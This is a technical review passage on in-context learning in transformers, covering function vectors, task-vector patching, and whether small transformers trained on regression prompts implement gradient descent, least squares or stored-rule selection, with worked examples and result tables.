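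They offer two conjectures. Induction might help a head learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as their attention serves more purposes. The first conjecture doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second doesn't easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

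Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. The HAPAX experiment, which suppressed copying during training, comes close to this test. Its results count against the idea that strong copying is a necessary first stage, although some induction heads survived.

### How the examples combine

A function vector averaged over many prompts doesn't show what any single example contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore computed a separate vector for each prompt, mostly in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. To isolate example *i*, they blocked attention so that the last token could see only that example and the query. This gave a partial vector $v_i$. They then approximated the full vector as a weighted sum:

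$$v_{\text{FV}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ belongs to a position in the prompt, such as the third example, and is the same for every prompt in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, was at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Inserting the predicted vectors into prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy achieved with the actual vectors.

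Attention is partly additive by design, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. Less obviously, fixed weights work well across prompts with different examples, so each example contributes almost independently of the others.

The weight a model gives each example can change when some examples identify the task more clearly than others, so fixed weights can't describe how it uses them. In a prompt about forming the past tense, "put: put" also fits the rule "repeat the word", while "go: went" does not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. On ordinary prompts, function-vector heads mostly gave more attention to recent examples. On the mixed prompts, they gave more attention to the unambiguous ones.

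In earlier layers, later examples can take in information from the ones before them, and this strengthens the preference. Wang and colleagues tested the effect by blocking this flow of information. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous, so an even split would give them 30% of the attention on examples. They received 32% with the flow blocked and 61% in the intact model.

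The exchange could improve the function vector by changing which positions the heads attend to, which depends on the query and key vectors, or what information they take from those positions, which depends on the value vectors. The team paired the queries and keys from each run with the values from each run, giving four combinations, and measured how well the resulting function vectors worked. Better-directed attention usually helped more, and more consistently, than the changes to the values, which helped in some cases and did harm in others.

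On most of the ambiguous tasks, the examples in the prompt determined which examples got attention. When the researchers computed the last token's query vector from a prompt with unrelated examples, attention moved towards the ambiguous ones. Changing the word to be answered mainly reduced the total attention on examples. Capitalisation was an exception because the word to be answered helped determine which examples were informative. Theoretical models of regression often assume instead that attention favours examples whose inputs resemble the input to be answered.

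If this account is right, a few uninformative examples should do limited damage to a prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest the account may also help explain why models tolerate some wrong labels, but they tested simple word tasks and did not trace what happens after the vector forms. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes the related idea that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and acts in a new prompt like one representative example.

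### Whether one position is enough

The early experiments suggested that a prompt's examples end up compressed into one vector at one position. Two later studies complicate this.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for transferable vectors throughout the prompt. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and confirmed the main findings in Qwen3 models. Each prompt listed questions and answers, marked by letters and colons. The team patched the residual stream at several of these marker tokens into the same token of a prompt without examples.

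In most tasks, the vector from the colon just before an answer restored the task, while vectors from the other layout tokens had almost no effect. But once the prompt had shown at least one full example, a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Many tokens therefore carry information about the task, but it is mainly just before an answer that this information takes a form that can make the model perform the task.

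Even at the right colon, a single vector was not always enough. Two of the 14 simple tasks were to count the colours or the fruit in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models achieved with the examples in the prompt. When a task required several outputs produced by different operations, such as an antonym followed by a translation, the vector supported only the first operation. Information about the later operations appeared at the commas between the answers, though patching the commas alone did not fully restore those operations.

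Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, report a more drastic failure. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one task and replaced a single internal vector with its average from prompts for another task. They tried this at the last token of the final example and at the first token of the query, in each of the model's 28 layers, and the model never switched to the other task. Replacing the vectors at all the example outputs together, in layer 8, worked much better for some pairs of tasks. When the examples showed word repetition and the vectors came from an uppercase task, the model switched to uppercase 94% of the time.

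| Study | Position of the inserted vector | Examples in the receiving prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | Last token before the answer | A different task | Model follows the vector in 77–95% of cases |
| Li and colleagues | Last token before the answer | None | Works for 12 of 14 simple tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Other layout tokens | None | Almost no effect in most tasks |
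| Cheng and Zhang | End of the last example, or start of the query | A different task | No switch at any layer |
| Cheng and Zhang | All example outputs, layer 8 | A different task | 94% for one pair of tasks, 16.7% on average over 56 |

Most of these results are compatible. Cheng and Zhang did not test the last token before the answer, which is where task vectors work, so their failure at two other positions does not refute Hendel and colleagues. Li and colleagues also found little at other positions. The additive account explains why changing all the outputs can succeed where changing one fails. Each example contributes a part, and the function-vector heads gather the parts at the end. If an experimenter replaces one part, the others still indicate the original task.

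The low average in the last row is harder to interpret. Only seven of the 56 pairs reached 50%, and all seven involved mechanical tasks such as uppercase, repetition and word length. Adding a full stop to the uppercase answers prevented a switch between two versions of the same task. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the example outputs store a template for the form of the answer, not an abstract task. But a matching form can't be enough to produce a switch. Sentiment and antonym tasks both call for a single word, yet the model switched between them only 6% of the time.

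The counting and multi-part tasks are therefore the better evidence against a single compact vector. Li and colleagues changed only one token in one layer at a time, and they caution that methods covering several layers might recover more. Hendel and colleagues had limited their claim to simple tasks with one-token answers.

### New formats and new inputs

Most tests of function vector transfer change the layout or the inputs but keep a familiar task, so they do not test task shift in the strict sense.

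Function vectors lose some accuracy when the prompt's layout changes slightly. Todd and colleagues tested theirs on 20 new templates with different prefixes and separators. With the vector added, GPT-J's average accuracy fell from 90.8% on the original template to 76.2% on the new ones when the prompt contained shuffled examples, and from 57.5% to 40.0% when it contained none. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given text such as "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", the model produced the antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

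Nadaf ran a larger test, with eight templates for each of the 12 tasks and every ordered pair of templates, or 4,032 pairs over the six models. For the most successful tasks in the Llama base model, moving a vector to another template lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The largest loss was 17.6 points, for Spanish translation. However, every template contained a word that pointed to the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the vector didn't have to identify the task alone. Adding the vector still raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points over the same templates without it, but the small losses are weaker evidence of how well a vector would work in a prompt with no such clue.

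Larger changes of format cause more trouble. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. They used three kinds of prompt: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple-choice in English. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format rather than by relation.

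Antonym vectors can push the model towards the language or format of the prompts they came from. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translation, and the researchers added an antonym vector to make the model answer "salty" with its English opposite. The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly favoured an opening bracket, which starts an answer in that format.

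Opiełka and colleagues found other heads whose outputs depended more on the relation and less on the format. They called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In the "salty" test, it raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from the English prompts, 54 when it came from the French prompts and 35 when it came from the multiple-choice prompts. But concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and hardly any effect in prompts without examples. The two sets of heads barely overlapped. The models thus have a more abstract representation of the relation, but mostly use a different one to produce the answer.

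In-context learning may still work in a new format where a stored function vector fails, because the model can compute a new vector from examples in that format. Opiełka and colleagues found that the same function-vector heads drove the answer when they patched activations from one format into another. The heads may therefore be robust to a change of format even though a stored copy of their output is not.

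The outcome for new inputs depends on the task. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences with word combinations that were not in the examples. One task was to find the negation word, such as "not". Another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

Yanaka and Yamamoto followed Todd and colleagues in counting only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples in the prompt. Vectors for finding the negation word worked on about 90% of these sentences in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the scope worked on 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the method and the form of the answer. Scope answers are longer, which may be part of the reason, but the models also did poorly when they had to give only the last word of the scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto could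 not tell whether the models had failed to capture the concept of scope or whether the task was hard to recognise from the examples. They also note that the models may have seen the test sentences during training.

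## Fitting a rule to the examples: regression and gradient descent

A function vector mostly triggers an ability the model already has. To study rule fitting on its own, researchers train small transformers from scratch on numerical rules. Each prompt gives examples of a new, randomly drawn rule, so the network has to infer the rule from those examples.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) established this kind of experiment. Its transformer, which had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, predicted linear functions of 20 numbers almost as well as least squares. Each function was a weighted sum, *y* = *w*·*x*, with a new random *w* in every prompt.

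Looking up a stored rule can't explain the network's accuracy. Garg and colleagues measured error on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The closest of the 32 million rules in the training data would leave an error of about 0.2, while the network got below 0.001 with 40 examples in the prompt. A network trained on only 10,000 rules did about as well, although its closest stored rule would leave an error of about 0.5.

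The team also trained networks on other families of rules. When only 3 of the 20 numbers mattered, the network nearly matched Lasso, a version of least squares that favours rules with few non-zero weights. On small decision trees with 100 examples, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard method for learning trees. Transformers can therefore learn different fitting procedures, depending on the family of rules they are trained on. These results do not show which algorithm the network runs on linear rules.

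### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent starts with a guess for *w* and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the targets *y* are the outputs given in the examples, the squared error is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

and one step with learning rate η changes the guess to

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

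Starting from *w* = 0, the first step gives $w_{\text{new}}=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

An attention head can compute this sum if it leaves out the softmax, which exponentiates the matches between query and keys and makes the attention shares add up to one. Attention without the softmax is called linear attention, and its output at the query is $W\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j$. This equals the gradient-step prediction when each key is an example's input, each value is its target, *q* is $x_{\text{query}}$ and *W* multiplies by η. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave this construction and extended it to several layers.

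Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the query is 3 and η is 0.1. The rule is *y* = 3*x*, so the right answer is 9. The first layer predicts 0.1 × (3×1×3 + 6×2×3) = 4.5, which corresponds to the rule *y* = 1.5*x*. It also subtracts this rule's predictions from the examples' targets, and the second layer repeats the process on what remains.

| Layer | Targets going in | Added to the prediction | Prediction |
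|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5, 3 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 0.75, 1.5 | 1.125 | 7.875 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 9. (Von Oswald and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of examples, so the same steps have a learning rate of 0.2 in their notation.)

A construction only shows that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples and compared it with the constructed layer. The two made almost the same predictions. After a simple rescaling of the trained weights, a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either. When the inputs or targets were enlarged beyond the training range, both layers' errors grew in the same way. This evidence is unusually strong because it concerns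 the weights as well as the outputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the match by proving that a single gradient step is the best one such layer can do.

The construction needs each example's input and target in the same token, but ordinary prompts put them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, and its performance matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before the network's error dropped during training, the first layer's output at each token began to depend on the neighbouring token. They concluded that the first layer copies each input and its target into one token and the second layer performs the gradient step, much as an induction head relies on an earlier head. The first layer learned to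 copy only when its attention used a softmax.

### Rival solvers

Many of the algorithms proposed for linear rules fit one formula:

$$\hat y=\Big(\sum_i y_i\,x_i\Big)^{\!\top} M\,x_{\text{query}}$$

Plain gradient descent, preconditioned gradient descent and least squares differ in the matrix *M*. For one step of plain gradient descent, *M* scales every direction by the same step size η. Preconditioned gradient descent uses different step sizes in different directions. If *M* is a fixed matrix, training can store it in the weights. In least squares, *M* is the inverse of $A=\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$, which the network has to compute from the inputs in the prompt.

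The one-layer network that Zhang and colleagues analysed takes a preconditioned step, using the divisor, a matrix that training fixed in its weights. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn and colleagues argue that training leads to preconditioned descent. Hsu, Shen and colleagues also use a stored matrix in their construction for curved rules, in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026). Early attention layers compute the powers of each input, and the last layer fits a linear rule to them, using the inverse covariance of the powers in training. The network's predictions approach those of polynomial regression as the number of examples grows, but only if the inputs keep the same distribution as in training.

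Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues. A variant they call GD++ matched them more closely. Before each step, it also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j\leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

Here *X* contains the example inputs as columns and γ is a number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so one learning rate suits all directions better. GD++ matched a two-layer network with the same weights in each layer, both inside and outside the training range. A five-layer network with separate weights needed separate settings for each layer, and simply averaging trained and constructed weights no longer worked. The evidence for GD++ in that network therefore comes mainly from its predictions.

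Newton's method is another candidate. One version improves *M* itself by repeating

$$M\leftarrow 2M-MAM$$

until *M* approaches the inverse of *A*. In the example, *A* is 1² + 2² = 5, so the inverse is 0.2. Starting from *M* = 0.1, the predictions are 4.5, 6.75, 8.44 and 8.96. Gradient descent gives 4.5, 6.75, 7.88 and 8.44. The first two predictions are identical, so only a test with more steps could separate the two algorithms.

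Researchers can look for such a difference by comparing how the error changes with more layers in the network and with more steps of the algorithm. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers with up to 64 layers on 20 examples of five-number inputs. At first, extra layers reduced the error faster than extra steps of gradient descent would. Liu and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues (2023) had reported similar results and suggested that the transformers use a higher-order algorithm such as Newton's method. But GD++ is also faster than plain gradient descent, so speed alone isn't evidence for Newton's method over GD++. The improvement then nearly stopped, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, which neither GD++ nor Newton's method would explain. The best transformers had a squared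 error of around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

A network could also compute the least-squares answer directly. For a straight line, the prediction at a query *u* is

$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(u-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages over the examples, *C* is the covariance of inputs and targets, and *V* is the variance of the inputs. For the two examples above, this gives 4.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 9 at once. The difficulty is the division, because attention multiplies and adds.

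Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, solves this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed spread. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second places *V* and −*V* in two entries of a four-number vector and puts much smaller values proportional to *C* in the other two. The spread of this vector depends almost entirely on *V*, so normalising it divides the small entries by *V* and leaves *C*/*V*. The construction is accurate only with many examples, because the query's blank target also enters the averages. (A similar construction with masked attention appears in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026).)

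Hagiwara reports that a trained transformer mainly used the closed-form solution rather than gradient descent. But the training penalised large weights and used the least-squares estimate as the target instead of the true output. Both choices may have favoured the closed-form solution.

Transformers may not all learn the same solver. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues constructed transformers that implement gradient descent and closed-form ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to least squares. They also found that trained networks closely matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data.

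### Making the targets larger

A network can fail on rescaled inputs and still be running gradient descent. In the worked example, each step halves the error because η is 0.1 and the squared inputs add up to 5. If the inputs double, the squares add up to 20, and the same learning rate makes the prediction alternate forever between zero and twice the right answer. If the inputs triple, the swings grow without limit. So a network that runs gradient descent with a learning rate fixed in its weights will fail under some covariate shifts. Von Oswald and colleagues saw both plain gradient descent and their trained layer get worse in this way.

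Changing the targets is a cleaner test. All the solvers above, in their exact form, multiply each target by a number that depends only on the inputs. If every target becomes ten times larger while the inputs stay the same, the prediction must also become ten times larger. Its squared error would grow by a factor of 100, and its error relative to the targets would not change.

Garg and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2022, multiplying either the rule's weights or the inputs by a constant. Multiplying the weights changes only the targets. The table gives the errors with 40 examples.

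| Multiplied by | Weights of the rule | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The researchers considered the network relatively robust to changes in the weights, and its errors did stay small under those changes. But tripling the weights raised the error about 46-fold, while an exactly proportional method would have raised it at most ninefold.

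Larger shifts make the failure much clearer. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, then made the targets ten times larger without changing the distribution of the inputs. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept about the same precision.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, measures the failure over a range of shifts. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1, then tested them with coefficients drawn from between −σ and σ and inputs still in the training range. The table shows squared errors for straight lines. Its second column shows the average squared target, calculated from these ranges, which is also the error of always predicting zero. Kernel ridge regression is a classical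 fitting method, used here with a polynomial kernel.

| σ | Average squared target | Transformer | Retrained without final normalisation | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 0.0000044 | 0.000022 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.000094 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.00021 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 44 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.0023 |

From σ = 1 to σ = 10, the error of kernel ridge regression grows about 100-fold, as expected when predictions scale in proportion to the targets. The transformer's error grows about three-million-fold. Relative to the average squared target, it rises from 0.002% at σ = 1 to about 2% at σ = 2 and 61% at σ = 10. Ordinary least squares remains exact throughout. The transformers' errors follow a similar pattern for all degrees from 1 to 6, which Naim and colleagues call a "cliff-shaped" collapse.

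These results are strong evidence that standard transformers trained this way do not run any of the exact solvers over the whole range, though they might still approximate one on familiar prompts.

### Why the fitting breaks down

Naim and colleagues propose two causes. The first is the final normalisation, which rescales the last residual stream before the network computes its prediction from it. The rescaled vector has a limited size, so the prediction can't exceed some maximum, however large the targets become. But this limit does not fully explain the failure, because a network retrained without the normalisation failed at almost the same shifts, as the table shows. That network's predictions also grew too slowly when the researchers multiplied all the targets in a prompt by a constant.

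The second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few examples. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of positions that a head attends to:

$$\text{effective context size}=\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This measure equals the number of positions when attention is spread evenly, and 1 when a single position gets all of it. Its average in the first layer fell to about 1.8 as the query moved further outside the training range. However, this measurement used distant queries with familiar examples, not the larger coefficients in the table. Flattening the attention didn't repair the predictions, even in networks trained that way from the start. Concentrated attention may contribute to the failure, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the output limit.

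Liu and colleagues point instead to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method require. They prove that a single layer of softmax attention with one head can't exactly square its inputs. In experiments, two-layer transformers learned to copy values and apply linear maps with squared errors of about 10⁻⁸, while an eight-layer transformer only got its error down to 10⁻⁶ when multiplying.

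Linear attention can multiply exactly, but Naim and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in networks trained with it. Liu and colleagues had more success by also changing the training. They trained networks with linear attention or gated convolutions (another operation that can multiply exactly) to reproduce individual steps of gradient descent, using a method that reduced the noise in training. When applied repeatedly, the convolutional network reached squared errors of about 10⁻¹³, and its error on larger targets was 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. A network can therefore run a general solver when explicitly trained to, but training on prompts alone doesn't seem to produce one reliably.

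The training data may be part of the reason. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) used the 20-number setting of Garg and colleagues but restricted the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. In two dimensions, the equivalent is training only on points along one line. The network learned to predict within this subspace but failed on inputs from the full space, where least squares still works. Garg and colleagues had trained on the full space and tested on a 10-dimensional subspace, and their network did well, with an error of 0.0014 at 20 examples.

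This failure rules out least squares as a description of the whole network, but the solver may not be the part that fails. Training on a subspace does little to teach the network to read inputs in the missing directions, so a sound solver might receive those inputs in a scrambled form. Hill and colleagues found very similar results when they restricted the rules instead of the inputs. All inputs were then familiar, but no training rule depended on the missing directions, so the network could ignore them without losing accuracy in training. Training rewards accurate predictions on the training distribution, and a general solver is only one way to make them. The variety of rules in training also affects which procedure develops, as the next section explains.

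Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. Just before the prediction, the residual streams of familiar prompts varied mainly along a few directions, and the top two were nearly the same from prompt to prompt. On shifted prompts, the variation was more spread out and its main directions were unstable. A measure of the pattern seen on familiar prompts correlated strongly with low error. This measure could help flag prompts on which the fitting is unreliable, but the correlation doesn't identify which computation fails.

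### Language models trained on text

All these networks were trained only on regression prompts. Language models are trained on ordinary text, so they may not learn anything similar. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models emerges through mechanisms like those they found, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of it. In an Alignment Forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, the writer complained that they had expected the paper to explain how GPT learns from a few examples.

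Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the constructions and regression experiments support only the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. In their view, this evidence does not support the separate claim that ordinary pretraining produces models whose in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on any well-defined task.

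One of their arguments is that if LLaMA-7B used the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in its query and key matrices would be zero, and the actual matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence because the construction requires only certain products of matrices to match, so a network that represents the inputs in a different set of directions could perform the same step with few zeros. It is harder to explain how a model using the construction would set its learning rate, which depends on the number of examples.

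Another argument against batch gradient descent is that language models are sensitive to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all examples, so their order doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference in LLaMA-7B by presenting eight news classification examples in ten orders. But an algorithm that takes one example at a time can depend on order, and so can a transformer in which each example attends only to the ones before it. The researchers also measured order sensitivity for two common variants of gradient descent used in training.

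Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training the model on the same examples. The two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. This is direct evidence against Dai and colleagues' (2023) claim that in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning, or further training, on the examples. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that the network fits a small model held in its internal activations, because training some or all of LLaMA's own weights might not resemble that process even if it occurs. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. The debate continued in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023).

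The shift tests indirectly weaken the case that language models use gradient descent to learn from examples in the prompt. Regression prompts are the setting most favourable to this hypothesis, and even there standard transformers depart from gradient descent when the targets get larger. But the transformers tested were small, and their failure on large targets is little evidence of how a language model handles words.

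A single gradient step weights each example by $x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}$, so examples that resemble the query count most. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads mostly gave more attention to recent or unambiguous examples, which doesn't look like a gradient step on the words themselves. But they tested simple word tasks that the model could already do, and a model might use a different procedure when the prompt contains numbers or a rule it hasn't seen before.

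## Stored tasks or a general rule: how training decides which is used

A network trained on a few rules can store them all in its weights and use the examples in the prompt only to identify which one applies. When there are many rules, computing the rule from the examples may work better. In small experiments, researchers can vary the training rules and observe which procedure the network learns.

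### Two formulas for one prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with two formulas for linear rules. In both, each target is *w*·*x* plus random noise with variance σ². The stored-task formula assumes that training covered *M* rules, $w^{(1)},\ldots,w^{(M)}$. It averages them and gives more weight to the rules that explain the examples well:

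$$\hat w_{\text{stored}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\,w^{(m)},\qquad p_m=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^{(m)}\!\cdot x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_i)^2\big)}$$

Ridge regression stores no rules and computes one from the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}+\sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

Ridge regression is least squares with σ² added to the sums of squared inputs, which pulls the weights towards zero when there are few examples. It has the smallest expected squared error when each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the stored-task formula has the smallest when every rule is one of the *M*.

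Suppose the stored slopes are 2 and 5, the noise variance is 0.25, the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the query is 3. The true slope is 3, so the right answer is 9. The squared errors sum to 1² + 2² = 5 for slope 2 and 2² + 4² = 20 for slope 5. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 10 and 40, so their weights are in the ratio $e^{-10}$ to $e^{-40}$. Slope 2 gets practically all the weight, so the formula predicts 6. Ridge regression divides 1×3 + 2×6 = 15 by 1² + 2² + 0.25 = 5.25, which gives a slope of about 2.86 and a prediction of 8.57.

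More examples from the same line would widen the gap. If they raised the sum of squared inputs from 5 to 50, ridge regression would predict 8.96, while the stored-task formula would assign an even higher probability to slope 2.

| True slope | Examples | Right answer | Stored-task formula | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 3), (2, 6) | 9 | 6.00 | 8.57 |
| 2 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
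| 2, with noise | (1, 2.5), (2, 4.5) | 6 | 6.00 | 6.57 |
| 30 | (1, 30), (2, 60) | 90 | 15.00 | 85.71 |

When the true slope is 2, the stored-task formula is more accurate than ridge regression. Two slightly wrong targets are still far more likely under slope 2 than under slope 5, so the formula's estimate stays close to 2. Ridge regression does not use the fact that the slope must be 2 or 5, so it fits part of the noise. A network trained only on these two slopes can therefore predict more accurately by storing them.

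The last row repeats the test with enlarged targets from regression experiments. The stored-task formula can't predict a slope above 5, no matter how large the targets are. A network that selects among stored rules would therefore fail that test even if it made no arithmetic errors.

### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on prompts with up to 16 examples, each with an input of 8 numbers. Before training, they drew *M* rules from a normal distribution. They used only those rules in the training prompts, with new inputs and noise in each prompt. They then tested the transformers on the training rules and on new rules from the same distribution.

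The training prompts contained only the *M* rules, so no method could have a lower expected training error than the stored-task formula. A network that minimised this error perfectly would therefore follow the formula and do badly on new rules. The main network, which had eight layers, did this when trained on up to about 64 rules. With more rules, its error on new rules fell well below the formula's and approached that of ridge regression, but its error on the training rules stayed above the lowest possible value.

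To find where one procedure takes over from the other, the team gave the network more training prompts without adding rules. With between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ (16,384) rules, the extra prompts made the network specialise in those rules, so its predictions became less like those of ridge regression, but from 2¹⁵ (32,768) rules onwards they became more like them. The switch came at the same point whether the team enlarged the training batches or doubled the number of training steps.

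This threshold marks the direction in which further training takes the network. Tests on rules halfway between two training rules showed that it is not where the network starts to cope with new rules. With 32 training rules, the network did no better at these midpoints than the stored-task formula. With 1,024 it did better than the formula but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

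Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was still selecting stored rules but had stored them imprecisely. They replaced each stored rule in the formula with a cloud of similar rules and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new rules. The network still did better. They also tested whether the network needed more training to specialise, by training a smaller, four-layer network for four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules, though no finite run can exclude a much later change.

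Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. Enlarging the small network, with either more layers or a wider residual stream, raised the threshold, so the network needed more variety before it stopped storing rules. Widening the main network did not change the threshold.

The threshold also rose with input length, from about 2¹⁴ rules for inputs of 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. This increase is slow compared with the exponential growth in the number of rules needed to cover the whole space. With 2²⁰ rules, the network stayed close to ridge regression at all three lengths, while the stored-task formula did increasingly worse by comparison as inputs got longer.

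The new rules in these tests came from the same distribution as the training rules, so they were new tasks but not strictly a task shift. Even above the threshold, the network's procedure depended on that distribution. When the team drew the rules' weights from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal one, the network approached the best method for Laplace weights instead.

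### Which tasks it takes

Thousands of training rules can still be very similar to one another. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied how widely the rules were spread. Each rule had ten weights, which they treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. Training used only points within an angle φ of a fixed direction, measured from the centre, which form a cap on the sphere. At 180°, the cap is the whole sphere. For each of 12 values of φ, they trained a ten-layer transformer on prompts of 50 examples, then tested it on rules from the whole sphere.

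With caps narrower than about 120°, the network did well on new rules from the cap and worse on rules outside it. With wider caps, it did about equally well on all rules, including those pointing almost directly away from the centre of the cap. When the targets contained noise with a variance of 0.25, this change came at about 135°.

An ideal stored-task method, which is restricted to rules inside the cap, can't do this. Given many examples of a rule outside the cap, it returns roughly the nearest rule inside. For a 120° cap and a rule 175° from its centre, the nearest rule in the cap is 55° away, and the expected squared error is about 0.85. The transformer's error was far lower. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the network generalised because it did not use the method that was optimal for its training rules.

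However, a 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, by simple geometry. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, and Goddard and colleagues still found the change at about 120°. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to depend on the proportion of the sphere that training covers. Depth didn't affect it either, in networks with two, three and ten layers.

With few examples in the prompt, networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares on rules from their own cap, because training had already narrowed the range of likely rules. In long prompts, however, the network trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares.

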